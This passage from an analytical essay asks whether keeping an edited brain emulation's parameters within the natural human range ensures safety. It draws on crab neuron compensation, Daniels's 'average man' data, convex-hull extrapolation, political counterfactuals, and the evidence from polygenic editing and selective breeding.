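Activity is unlikely to be the only signal neurons use to regulate their ion channels. Viteri, Temporal and Schulz (2024), in *Distinct Strategies Regulate Correlated Ion Channel mRNAs and Ionic Currents*, studied a crab neuron that is active only some of the time. Its currents were correlated while it was silent, with no activity to guide the feedback, and its channel messenger RNAs were correlated after eight hours of activity. Fruit fly neurons also seem to have a more specific mechanism. According to *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis*, losing the potassium channel Shal sets off changes in gene activity particular to that loss.

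Compensation can repair a circuit as well as build one. Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, review experiments in which researchers cut off the crab ganglion's inputs. The pyloric rhythm stopped, came and went for a while, and returned to normal over several days. The recovered circuits often worked with a different combination of conductances than before.

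### Changing one number in a finished emulation

An emulation could easily lack these processes. Its makers might measure or estimate each conductance once and store it as a fixed number, which would be enough to reproduce a brain's behaviour over a few minutes. If an engineer then changed the density of one type of channel, the others would stay the same, whereas the same change in a living brain would start days of adjustment.

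This weakens the evidence from healthy people about which parameter values are safe to copy. Suppose a healthy woman has unusually high sodium conductance throughout her cortex. She may be well only because her potassium channels have been adjusting to it since before she was born. Her sodium value is within the healthy range for that single parameter, but copying it alone into someone else's emulation would leave out the potassium adjustments. The engineer would need to copy those too or enable the emulation to make its own.

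Building compensation into the model would create a different problem, because feedback counteracts improvements as well as damage. If an engineer made neurons more excitable to speed up thought, the simulated cells would detect the extra activity and reduce it. To keep the gain, the engineer might also have to raise the target activity level, and nobody has measured the healthy range of such targets in people.

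Compensation does not always succeed. The feedback in Stolting and Beer's study responds to each neuron's average activity, which can be the same whether the neurons fire in the right order or the wrong one. They produced many simplified pyloric circuits, searched for the best feedback rules for each, and then disturbed the circuits' parameters. Some circuits could reliably recover the correct order, but others could not, whatever rules they had. Recovery was reliable only when every state the feedback could reach that had the target activity levels also had the correct order. By analogy, an edited emulation could return to a normal level of brain activity and still reason badly.

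Compensation also works better for some changes than for others. *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion* (Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary, 2020) reports simulations in which feedback kept neurons working while they grew to several times their original size, but removing particular kinds of channel could make it fail. Growth affects every channel at once and happens to every crab, while an engineer's edit to one kind of channel is more like a deletion. *Cell types, network homeostasis, and pathological compensation* (O'Leary, Williams and colleagues) reports cases in which the compensation itself caused the loss of function.

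### Circuits that are alike until conditions change

Because different parameters can produce the same behaviour, two circuits can look identical but have different weaknesses. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) demonstrated this in living tissue in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*. They took the neurons that set the pace of the pyloric rhythm in 14 crabs, blocked most of the signals from the rest of the circuit, and slowly heated the neurons from 11°C to 31°C. This species experiences daily temperature swings between about 8°C and 24°C.

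Up to 19°C, all the pacemakers sped up similarly. At higher temperatures, three kept speeding up to 31°C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. Some stopped gradually, with smaller and smaller waves, while others switched abruptly between a full rhythm and none. The team then built simple models with slightly different parameters. Models that behaved almost identically at 11°C also diverged when hot, and their exact parameters at 11°C determined how they failed.

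All 14 crabs had pacemakers that worked at ordinary temperatures, so they would all have qualified for a healthy sample, but that sample would have shown little about how each would respond to 31°C. An emulation might face several comparably unusual conditions at once, such as running without sleep or receiving inputs unlike those from any human body.

Changing a parameter can expose hidden differences, just as heat does. Alonso and Marder (2019), in *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior*, selected six model neurons that all burst about once a second, although their conductances differed by up to threefold. They then gradually removed one channel at a time. When they cut one calcium conductance by 30%, three of the neurons kept bursting, at different rates, and the other three began firing without pauses. Removing the delayed-rectifier potassium channel had nearly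 the same effect on all six.

One of the six neurons was especially fragile. Cutting its calcium conductance by 10% made its bursts irregular, and a 20% cut produced a completely different pattern. The constant L in the smoothness inequality can therefore be small for one neuron and very large for another that behaves identically before the edit. An engineer who found a 20% cut harmless in one emulation could not assume it would be harmless in a second emulation that thought equally well.

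How well a model circuit tolerates change also depends on which kind of parameter changes. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 model pyloric circuits with similar rhythms and changed their parameters at random. All 100 lost their rhythm more readily from changes to the ion channels within the neurons than from changes to the synapses between them. This may be partly because each circuit had 27 channel conductances and only seven synaptic ones, so more could go wrong. Even so, simpler emulations could miss this sensitivity. For example, the fly brain model described earlier has no separate ion channels, so no test of it could reveal the problem.

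The effects of hidden differences between circuits are sometimes predictable. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) simulated 7,690 circuits of two neurons that took turns firing. They increased or reduced each channel conductance and recorded how far the timing shifted. Certain combinations of a few conductances predicted how a circuit would respond to a particular change, even when the other conductances were unknown. The responses to changing two conductances separately also predicted the response to changing both together, though the combined response was not their sum. An engineer could look for similar patterns by disturbing copies of an emulation, but a human brain has far more parameters than a two-neuron circuit, and it is much harder to measure whether a brain is thinking correctly than whether two cells are taking turns.

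## Measurements of 4,063 pilots and the problem of new combinations

A person has far more measurable features than a crab neuron has conductances, and with many features, even a combination of ordinary values can be hard to find. Gilbert Daniels's *The "Average Man"?* (1952), a short US Air Force technical note, is the best-known demonstration of this. The Air Force had measured 4,063 of its flying personnel in 1950. Daniels picked ten of the measurements and counted a man as average on each if he was within roughly 0.3 SD of the mean. For height, that meant between about 174 and 178 cm. About a quarter of the men were average in height, and between 24% and 42% were average on each of the other nine measurements.

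He then went through the measurements one at a time and dropped every man who was not average. The last column below shows how many would have remained if the measurements were independent, so that a man of average height was no more likely than anyone else to have an average chest.

| After checking | Men remaining | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Height (1st) | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest (2nd) | 302 | 266 |
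| Sleeve length (3rd) | 143 | 82 |
| Torso circumference (5th) | 28 | 6 |
| Neck (7th) | 6 | 0.7 |
| Thigh (9th) | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length (10th) | 0 | 0.01 |

Nobody was average on all ten measurements. Body measurements are correlated, so men passed more checks before failing one than the last column predicts. Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the two men who had passed nine checks, and only 62 of those measurements were in the middle 40% of the population.

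The ten measurements were ones used in designing clothes, although later accounts often describe this as a study of cockpits. Daniels remarked that cockpit measurements would have given much the same result. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise with a slightly wider definition of average. Three of 6,068 American soldiers were average on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians were. At the soldiers' rate, about 4 million people in the world would be (the paper's figure of 387 million is a mistake).

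A combination of traits can be new without being far from known ones. Daniels's sample included no man who was average on all ten measurements, so such a man would have been a new combination to someone who had only that sample. Nobody would expect him to be ill. If the measurements were independent, the nearest of the 4,063 men would be about 1 SD from him, with all ten differences combined, while two men picked at random would be about 4.5 SD apart.

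### Exceptional on several traits at once

An engineer is more likely to want high values than average ones. About 1 person in 740 is more than 3 SD above average on any given trait, so if traits are independent, the share of people above that level on k of them is

(1/740)ᵏ.

About 1 in 400 million people would be expected to score more than 3 SD above average on three unrelated traits, or 20 of the people now alive. For four traits, it is about 1 in 300 billion. Roughly 117 billion people have ever been born, so the expected number in all of history is 0.4. An emulation that scored this high on four unrelated traits would probably be the first such mind, even though about ten million living people score this high on any one of them.

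This is less alarming than it sounds, because someone at 2.9, 3.1, 3.2 and 2.8 SD just misses the requirement. If all four traits follow bell curves, the nearest of the 117 billion people should be about a quarter of an SD from the point exactly 3 SD above average on every trait.

Correlation changes the picture a great deal. For two traits with a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for height and weight gives a squared distance from the average of

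(9 − 9 + 9) / 0.75 = 12

for someone at +3 SD on both, and

(9 + 9 + 9) / 0.75 = 36

for someone at +3 SD on one and −3 SD on the other. About 650,000 living people should be above +3 SD on both traits. Fewer than one should be above +3 SD on the first and below −3 SD on the second. Each value is equally extreme in the two cases, so the direction of an edit matters as well as its size.

Mental abilities tend to be positively correlated, which is encouraging for someone who wants to raise them all. Suppose every pair among ten abilities has a correlation of 0.5. A mind at +3 SD on all ten then has a squared distance of about 16, compared with 90 if the abilities were independent. Raising one ability while lowering another would take an emulation away from real people much faster. These figures assume that abilities correlate as strongly among exceptional people as among ordinary ones, but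 psychologists have tested few exceptional people.

### How many people it takes to surround a newborn

The convex hull, the rubber band around the dots, could define which combinations count as inside the range. A point can be inside the hull only if, for every weighting of the traits, at least one real person scores as high as it does. For a mind at +3 SD on four independent traits, equal weights are the hardest test. The four values add up to 12, and the SD of such sums is 2, so the mind is 6 SD above average on the total. About 115 of the 117 billion people should have scored higher, so it is probably inside the hull even though nobody may ever have exceeded 3 SD on all four. With six traits, the total is 7.3 SD above average and the expected number of people that high is 0.01, so that mind is almost certainly outside.

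With enough traits, the hull also leaves out ordinary people. On n independent traits, a typical person is about √n SD from the average, because many small differences add up. In any one direction, the most extreme of 117 billion people is about 7 SD from the average. A typical newborn is therefore farther from the average than the hull usually reaches once n exceeds about 50, where √n passes 7.

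Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, made this argument about machine learning with a theorem by the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi. As they state it, a new point drawn evenly from an n-dimensional ball almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below

2^(n/2) / n.

When N is 117 billion, this happens in more than 86 dimensions. The conclusion is right, but this threshold is for a stricter condition, that none of the N points lies inside the hull of the others. A single new point falls outside the hull in far fewer dimensions. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) proved in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* the corresponding results for the ball and for bell curves. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid (1992) proved in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* a corresponding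 result for traits spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum.

| How people are distributed | People needed to surround a typical newborn | Dimensions at which 117 billion stop being enough |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly through a ball | n^((n+1)/2) | about 17 |
| Evenly and independently on each trait | 2.136ⁿ | about 34 |
| Independent bell curves | e^(n/2) | about 51 |

The last column is approximate because the theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. Bell curves are the most realistic of the three for human traits, so 51 is a better figure than 86.

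A human emulation would have more than 10¹⁴ synapse strengths. Many would be closely related, but they could hardly be reduced to 50 independent numbers. Nearly every baby would therefore count as an extrapolation from everyone born before under the hull test. Averages always fall inside the hull, including the average that failed in the crab neurons. A natural-range rule based on the hull of all parameters would therefore exclude nearly every healthy child and allow some mixtures that don't work.

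### Distance from known cases

Balestriero and colleagues studied image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures to label new ones. Using the features that a trained classifier computes from each picture, they checked whether new pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With ten randomly chosen features, at least 90% did. With 30, only 14% of handwritten digits and at most 1% of photographs did. Good classifiers still label most new pictures correctly, so they concluded that falling outside the hull is a poor indicator of failure.

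In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepted the geometry but disputed the choice of dimensions. A classifier may compute 128 features from each picture, but a few underlying numbers might determine nearly all of them. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 features and found that eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this smaller space, nearly all new pictures were inside the hull.

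With 16 numbers per picture, about half of the new pictures were inside the hull, so the two criteria could be compared. Distance to the nearest training picture predicted the classifier's mistakes much more reliably than whether a picture was inside the hull. The classifier was usually right about pictures just outside the hull if they were close to a training picture, but it was more likely to misread pictures inside the hull that were far from any training picture.

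*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that a case outside the hull can still resemble the training data, but that people and programs both make more mistakes there. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions count as extrapolation by the hull test but as interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie.

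If a few numbers could summarise a healthy brain, an engineer could check edits against them. But a summary learned from unedited brains depends on relationships that an edit may break. For example, height and weight can be compressed into a single number for size by adding up how many SDs a man is above average on each. This number describes most men quite well, but it would be exactly average for the starving man from the earlier example, who is 2.5 SD above average in height and 2.5 SD below average in weight.

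Balestriero and colleagues demonstrated a similar loss of information. They took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the hull of the others, and flattened them into two dimensions with eight standard methods. Many corners then appeared to be surrounded by others.

Some edits would change a feature that does not vary among people, for example by adding a kind of ion channel that no human has. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), calls predictions of this kind hyperpolation and expects them to be even less reliable than ordinary extrapolation. Measuring more people would not help predict the effects of such an edit, because none of them would have the new feature.

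### Canada as an autocracy

The hull is more useful with only a few variables. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, used it to test "what if" questions in political science, such as how a country would have fared under a different form of government. Their data described countries by type of government, trade, infant mortality, population density and a few other variables.

One of their questions is what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 with everything else unchanged. The world had plenty of autocracies and several countries like Canada, but no autocracy resembled Canada on the other variables, so this case is outside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 is inside, because there were autocracies much like Poland. Changing Canada's government and holding the rest fixed is much like changing one parameter of a finished emulation. Whether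 history or human data can help depends on the values of all the other variables or parameters.

King and Zeng then imagined turning every full democracy in their data into an autocracy and every autocracy into a full democracy. Of the 5,814 cases, each covering one country in one year, only 28.4% stayed inside the hull. The share was about 54% for democracies but only 18% for autocracies.

They avoid the other cases because the answer would depend mostly on the choice of model. A straight line and a gentle curve can fit the same data equally well and still give very different predictions a short distance beyond it. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) proves that the possible disagreement between models grows with distance from the data, provided that the outcome changes continuously. This result is about how wrong a prediction could be, so it does not imply that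 distant cases, such as Canada under a dictator, would turn out badly.

King and Zeng also recognised that a point inside the hull can be far from any data, so they added a measure of closeness. For each variable, they divide the difference between two cases by the variable's range, then average the results across variables. They count a case as nearby if the average is below about 0.1. About a quarter of their data was near the hypothetical case of Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, and essentially none was near that of Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996.

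Critics proposed more permissive measures. In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng concede that their own tests may be too cautious if the critics' assumptions hold, but point out that nobody can test those assumptions with observational data. The natural-range rule may also be too cautious, but only someone who knew how a brain's parameters combine could safely go beyond the observed cases.

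### Closeness with thousands of parameters

"Inside the range" could therefore mean close to real people, a criterion that worked better than the hull for classifiers. But with thousands of parameters, hardly anyone is close to anyone else. Two random people are about √(2n) SD apart across n independent parameters. For 1,000 parameters that is about 45 SD, and a person's closest match among eight billion people would still be about 39 SD away.

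An edited emulation is thus almost always closer to the person it came from than to any other real person. So requiring an emulation to stay close to real people amounts to requiring a small edit, which is the rival criterion that doesn't depend on the human range.

A small edit can still take an emulation far outside the natural human range. Suppose an engineer strengthens 10,000 independent groups of excitatory synapses by 0.1 SD each. This moves the emulation 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 SD from where it started, about a fourteenth of the typical distance between two random people. But total excitation, the sum of the 10,000 strengths measured in each group's SDs, rises by 1,000. Among people that sum has an SD of only 100, so the edit raises it by 10 SD, to a level no living person approaches. If seizures depend on total excitation, the edit could be disastrous even though no single group of synapses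 has changed noticeably.

| Case | Every value seen in someone | Inside the hull | Close to real cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 192.5 cm and 50 kg | Yes | No | No | Starving |
| Man average on Daniels's ten measurements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably healthy |
| Average of the 164 one-spike crab neurons | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Wrong firing pattern |
| Typical newborn, judged on 100 independent traits | Yes | No | No | Usually healthy |
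| Emulation with 10,000 synapse groups each 0.1 SD stronger | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown, possibly seizures |

Everything in the table passes when values are checked one at a time, so that test is too weak. The hull and closeness tests both reject the starving man, but they also reject the newborn. Closeness is the strongest candidate when it is measured on quantities that affect how a brain works, such as total excitation or the balance between two channels. Finding those quantities requires knowing the mechanisms involved, which a list of parameter ranges does not provide.

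### Every child is a new combination

The newborn in the table is the best argument against worrying much about new combinations. Each parent can pass on about 8 million different sets of chromosomes, even before counting the pieces that paired chromosomes exchange. One couple could therefore have about 70 trillion genetically different children, several hundred times the number of people ever born. Almost every child has a combination of genes that nobody has had before, yet only about 1 baby in 33 has a major birth defect, and many of those defects have causes other than the new combination.

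This success is partly due to selection for variants that work in many combinations, as described earlier. Variants that reduce the harm from bad combinations also tend to spread. Someone combining many helpful variants can reasonably expect most of them to work well together.

The protection is weaker for rare combinations. Suppose 1 person in 100 carries variant A, 1 in 100 carries variant B, and people who carry both have 10% fewer children. Only 1 in 100 carriers of A also carries B, so A reduces its carriers' average number of children by only 0.1%. If the harm also required a third, equally rare variant, the average reduction would be 0.001%, and selection would hardly affect A. An engineer who gathers many rare variants into one genome creates the combinations that selection has had the least opportunity to act on.

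Children are also drawn from the natural distribution. A child's genome is new in its details, but helpful and harmful variants largely offset one another, so the totals are usually unremarkable. Billions of healthy births are therefore good evidence about new mixtures with ordinary totals, but poor evidence about a mind at +3 SD on six unrelated traits, a combination that has probably never occurred.

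Some unworkable combinations end in miscarriage, so they are missing from data on babies' health. An edited emulation of an adult would not go through this early screening or the years in which a child's brain adjusts to its genes.

The argument is also about genes, whereas an emulation copies a brain that has already developed. A daughter who inherits half her genes from each parent grows one brain, whose parts adjust to each other as they develop. Combining her mother's hippocampus with her father's cortex would join parts that developed separately, which natural reproduction never does. The parents' memories would not match either.

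### How much the parameters interact

An untried combination is an extrapolation in the strict sense, even if every value in it is common. The danger depends on how far away the nearest real people are and on how strongly the parameters interact. A simple model shows why interactions matter more as the number of edits grows. Suppose an engineer moves k parameters by x SD each, each SD improves performance by a, and each pair of edits has an extra effect of b × x². The total change is

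kax + ½k(k − 1)bx².

The first term is the prediction of an additive model, which ignores interactions. Suppose each interaction is only a hundredth as strong as a single effect, and every edit is 3 SD. With two edits, the interaction changes the predicted gain by 1.5%, which is too small to notice. With 100 edits, there are 4,950 pairs. If every interaction is harmful, their combined harm is about one and a half times the predicted gain, so the emulation ends up worse than it started. If half are harmful and half are helpful, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 2%.

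The evidence from children suggests that interactions among common gene variants are closer to the second case, while the crab neurons show that at least some ion channels are closer to the first. An engineer would want to know which kind of interaction is more common among the parameters to be changed. Human data can hardly settle this for extreme values, because in a database of half a million people, only about one would be above +3 SD on both of two independent parameters, too few to reveal an interaction.

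## Gene-editing proposals and the record of selective breeding

Genetics offers better data on extreme combinations than brain research does. Geneticists have compared the genomes and traits of more than a million people, and breeders have spent over a century producing plants and animals with traits far outside their natural range. Some advocates of editing human embryos see this record as evidence that human abilities could rise far above their present limits, although they propose to stay near those limits at first.

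### Ten thousand coins

Their starting point is the *additive model*, in which each gene variant adds a fixed amount to a trait, whatever the other variants are. Benson-Tilsen illustrates it with 10,000 fair coins. Each head raises a trait such as intelligence by the same small amount, and some of the coins stand for upbringing and luck rather than genes. The average person has 5,000 heads, with an SD of

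√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50.

Someone with 10,000 heads would have 5,000 more than average, or 100 standard deviations. Even the luckiest of the 117 billion people ever born would have only about 5,350 heads, so nearly half of that person's coins would still be tails.

The physicist Hsu (2014) used similar arithmetic in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* to argue that people could be far cleverer than anyone in history. He put the mathematician John von Neumann at roughly +6 SD, or 5,300 heads in the coin version. He thought that combining variants people already carry could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

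The figure of 10,000 variants is rough. Hsu compared the genomes of several thousand people in pairs, and estimated that each SD of difference in height or intelligence went with about 40 extra genetic differences. The random error was somewhat larger than 40, so he treats 10,000 as an approximate upper limit. The variants are also probably not like fair coins, since he thinks most of the relevant ones are uncommon and slightly harmful. In his toy example, each of 10,000 harmful variants has a frequency of 10%. The average person then has 1,000 of them, the SD is about 30, and someone with none would be 33 SD above average, which is a third of the original figure but still far above anyone who has ever lived.

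There is good evidence that the additive model works among ordinary people. Relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share. In the studies Hsu cites, the correlation in IQ is 0.82 for identical twins raised together, 0.47 for full siblings and 0.05 for unrelated children adopted into the same family. Selection for variants that work in many combinations, described in the last section, also favours additivity.

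Another of Hsu's reasons is that two uncommon variants seldom occur in the same person, so even a strong interaction between them hardly affects the differences among people. This is less reassuring for an engineer, because the additive model could fit the population well while missing many strong interactions that would matter once an editor combined hundreds of uncommon helpful variants in one genome. Replacing uncommon harmful variants with the common version should be safer in this respect, because it leaves fewer uncommon variants to interact.

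### How far the proponents would go

In *How to Make Superbabies*, GeneSmith and kman (2025) propose putting the additive model into practice. The two pseudonymous writers, who founded a gene-editing company, estimate that choosing the best of 500 embryos would raise a child's IQ about 12 points above the parents' average, and that making 500 edits to one embryo would raise it by about 50 points. They later increased the second estimate to about 85.

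GeneSmith and kman also state a version of the natural-range rule. For the first generation of edited people, they "probably don't want to push much outside the bounds of natural human variation", though later generations could go further. Breeders have pushed animals tens of standard deviations beyond any natural genome, but they had many generations to check the results.

The bounds are rather loose. They think 50 extra years of life expectancy would be a sensible limit in practice, because it would reach the edge of the natural human lifespan. Added to their baseline of 77, this gives an average of 127, but the oldest person on record died at 122. For intelligence, kman mentions a target of about +7 SD. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 780 billion is above that level, so the expected number of such people in all of history is 0.15, and their rule therefore allows a first generation whose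 typical member would probably be cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

Benson-Tilsen's limit depends on whether the body still works, not directly on how rare a trait is. In *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022), he calls the conditions a biological system can handle its "regime of adaptedness". Performance often changes smoothly inside this regime but collapses a little way outside it. For example, someone who can lift a certain weight cannot lift four times as much by burning four times the calories, and a stomach that digests a day's food every day cannot take twenty days' food at once.

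He strongly advises against leaving this regime and thinks a target of +9 SD in intelligence could be quite dangerous. He thinks +6 SD is probably reachable, though he isn't very confident, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of +7 SD. These positions are consistent only if the regime extends to at least +7 SD. About eight living people should be above +6 SD, but no intelligence test can identify them, so nobody can check whether they are well. Von Neumann's life is evidence that one brain worked at a very high level, but it doesn't follow that most brains would work at that level, or that a brain with several hundred edits would work as his did.

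Benson-Tilsen would be surprised but not shocked if parents aimed for an average IQ of 170 and their children averaged 155. An average of 125 would shock him and change his mind. He therefore expects the additive model to become somewhat less accurate at the top of the human range, but not to fail.

### The overshoot objection

One reader of *How to Make Superbabies* objected that the model could break suddenly. If gene variants work by adjusting a modest number of brain settings, such as how readily neurons fire or how fast synapses change, and most people's settings are slightly wrong, then a variant that moves a setting the right way helps. But an editor who adds every such variant would push the setting past its best value. Similarly, basketball players who are 2 metres tall are much better than those who are 1.7 metres tall, but someone 2.6 metres tall can barely play.

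A toy curve shows how this could escape notice. Let x be one setting, measured in SDs from the average person's, and let performance be

8x − x².

Near zero the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 8.

| Setting x | Straight-line prediction | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 12 |
| 8 | 64 | 0 |

Performance peaks at x = 4 and returns to the average person's level at x = 8, where the line predicts its highest value. If the setting follows a bell curve, the straight line still explains 64/66, or 97%, of the variation in performance among people. A researcher could truthfully report that the trait is almost entirely additive. Only about 16 people in a database of 500,000 would be past the peak, too few to reveal it if measurements were noisy.

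The danger depends heavily on how many settings there are. Suppose k independent settings each follow this curve and their effects add up. To raise the trait by a predicted T SDs, an editor who moves all the settings equally has to move each one by only T/√k. The actual gain is then about

T − T²/(8√k).

If the variants all act through one setting, the actual gain is only 0.9 SD when the additive model predicts 7 SD. With ten settings it is 5.1 SD, and with a hundred, 6.4 SD. The model can therefore stay roughly accurate well beyond the human range if thousands of variants act through hundreds of separate settings, but it fails early if they act through a few. Nobody knows which is true of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen leans towards many settings, because the brain is so complex that there should be many ways to improve it.

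GeneSmith replied that much human genetic variation consists of harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. One such mutation might make neurons slightly less efficient and slow everything in the brain a little. Removing it is unlikely to overshoot, because a brain cannot have fewer than zero faults. This explanation is close to Grace's view that clever people are better examples of the same design. If it is right, the curve would flatten at the top rather than turn down.

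The reply works for variants that are simply faults, but it is unclear how many are. According to Benson-Tilsen, kman has suggested that such mutations are not the main source of variation in IQ. He guesses that some variants simply impair how the brain works, some enlarge the brain or its energy supply, and some shift resources from one mental process to another. Removing the first kind is fairly safe, but the other changes could go too far.

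Benson-Tilsen points out that even removing harmful gene variants could cause problems. If thousands of slightly harmful variants each reduce a person's height by a few millimetres, a child with none of them might be dangerously tall, even though each repair would be beneficial on its own. The variants may have helped keep the body as a whole within its limits.

### Scores built from ordinary people

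An editor uses a *polygenic score*, which adds up the estimated effects of all the variants a person has, to choose which variants to edit. *superbabies putting the pieces together* describes using the score either to rank existing genomes or to provide a "wish list" of variants that together would give an extremely high score. The wish list is a much harder test of the score, because ranking involves only genomes that already occur naturally.

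A 2025 critique of GeneSmith and kman's statistics accepts that editing might work but questions their numbers. About 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130. A gain of 85 points would take an average child to 185, a level that only about 60 living people are expected to exceed. Any prediction of so large a gain would depend mostly on the choice of model, as with King and Zeng's extreme questions in political science, and more data on ordinary people would do little to settle the matter.

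The critique also questions whether the variants cause the IQ differences associated with them. For example, a variant might make parents more attentive, so that they notice mould in a child's bedroom. Their children would inherit the variant and grow up cleverer, but the cleaner air would be the cause. Editing the variant into a child would not raise that child's intelligence, though it might help the next generation. Also, when researchers estimate thousands of small effects and pick out the largest, chance will have exaggerated many of those they pick.

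The critic's guess was that two thirds of the variants have no causal effect, and that the moderately large effects are overestimated by 20 to 50%. Applied to the original forecast of 50 points, this would leave

50 × ⅓ ÷ 1.5 ≈ 11

to

50 × ⅓ ÷ 1.2 ≈ 14

points, about what GeneSmith and kman expect from choosing the best of 500 embryos. That is probably too harsh, since they had already tried to allow for uncertainty about which variants are causal. GeneSmith cites an estimate that indirect effects, such as those of attentive parents, make up about 18%, and says that the revised forecast allows for them. On extrapolation GeneSmith mostly agrees with the critic. The evidence is not yet enough, and a useful check would be whether the scores predict equally well for people with low, middling and high scores.

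Non-causal variants and exaggerated effect estimates would mainly make an enhancement smaller than expected, whereas overshoot could leave someone worse off than before. An engineer working from correlations between brain measurements and IQ would face both problems.

### Very tall men

Height is the best human trait for testing the additive model far from the average, because it depends on thousands of variants and is easy to measure. The model does well within the ordinary range. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* used 3,198 variants to score 158,951 British volunteers. The score explained 32% of the variation in height, and each additional SD of score was associated with an additional 0.56 SD of height. The study's preprint classified only 244 people, or about 1 in 650, as departing from the additive prediction. But only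 about five people in a sample of that size should have a score above +4 SD, so the study provides little evidence about the model at such extremes.

Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player, is 2.29 metres tall and had no known medical condition when researchers studied him. Many men of that height have a disorder of the pituitary gland, which makes growth hormone. *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height* (Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues, 2018) puts his height at 8.6 SD above the average for American men. The researchers scored him on 2,910 common variants and compared him with 1,020 other people. His score was the highest, at 4.2 SD above average. He had two copies of the version linked to greater height at 465 places in the genome, and two copies of the version linked to lower height at only 267.

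GeneSmith cites Bradley as someone whose additive effects made him an extreme outlier. The size of his score fits that account. If scores correlate with height at 0.56, a man 8.6 SD above average in height should have a score of about

0.56 × 8.6 = 4.8 SD.

If tall variants lost their effect when piled up, someone would need an even higher score to reach his height. Bradley's was slightly lower.

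There are several reasons not to rely on this. His score predicted only about 1 centimetre of extra height, although he is 52 centimetres taller than average. The score had almost no correlation with height (0.06) among 407 of the other people, so it was a poor predictor. Even the better British score would predict only about 14 centimetres of extra height for someone at +4.2 SD. Sexton and colleagues suggest that the rest of his extra height comes from the environment and from interactions between genes, although variants missing from the score could explain much of it.

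Bradley also entered the study because he was already tall. His case shows that a very tall man can have a very high score, but anyone editing genes needs to know what happens to people given a very high score. To find out, researchers would have to choose people by their scores and then measure all of them, including those who turned out short or ill.

Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 2.72 metres tall, about 15 SD above average, and died at 22 after years of trouble with his legs and circulation. A hormonal disorder caused his growth, so his illness may not have come from his height alone. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless infers that the human body cannot develop properly at such a size. Any 50 variants for height might be harmless together, because a heart can easily supply a body a few centimetres taller. But 1,000 together could overload the heart, and studies of pairs of variants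 would not detect this interaction.

### Maize and chickens

Breeders have gone much further than 15 SD. In 1896, agricultural scientists in Illinois began with 163 ears of maize and selected for more oil in some plants and less in others. After more than 100 generations, the high and low strains differed by about 32 times the original SD, according to a passage from the geneticist James Crow that Hsu quotes. The high-oil strain had risen from just under 5% oil to about 20% and was still improving. The low-oil strain ran into the limit of zero oil, which no additive model includes.

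Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are the more famous case. GeneSmith and kman put their weight at about 40 SD above that of their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl. They compare this to a man 14 feet tall, which is a little misleading because the 40 SD refers to weight, not height. If men average 75 kg with an SD of 10 kg, a man 40 SD above the mean would weigh 475 kg. Most of the change in broilers came from combining existing genetic variants in the same birds, and new mutations contributed little.

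Much of the increase in chickens' size from selective breeding happened recently. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a strain preserved since 1957 and a commercial strain from 2005 on the same feed. At 56 days, chickens from the older strain weighed 0.9 kg and those from the newer one weighed 4.2 kg. Breeding companies produce roughly one generation a year, so this change took about 50 generations.

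| What breeders selected for | Gain | Generations | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil in maize | High and low strains 32 SD apart | Over 100 | Smaller kernels and lower yields in the high-oil strain |
| Weight of broilers | 40 SD above the wild ancestor | Thousands, about 50 of them from 1957 to 2005 | Lameness, heart failure, constant hunger in breeding birds |
| Eggs laid by hens | From about one a month to nearly one a day | Thousands | Weak bones, because eggshells take so much calcium |

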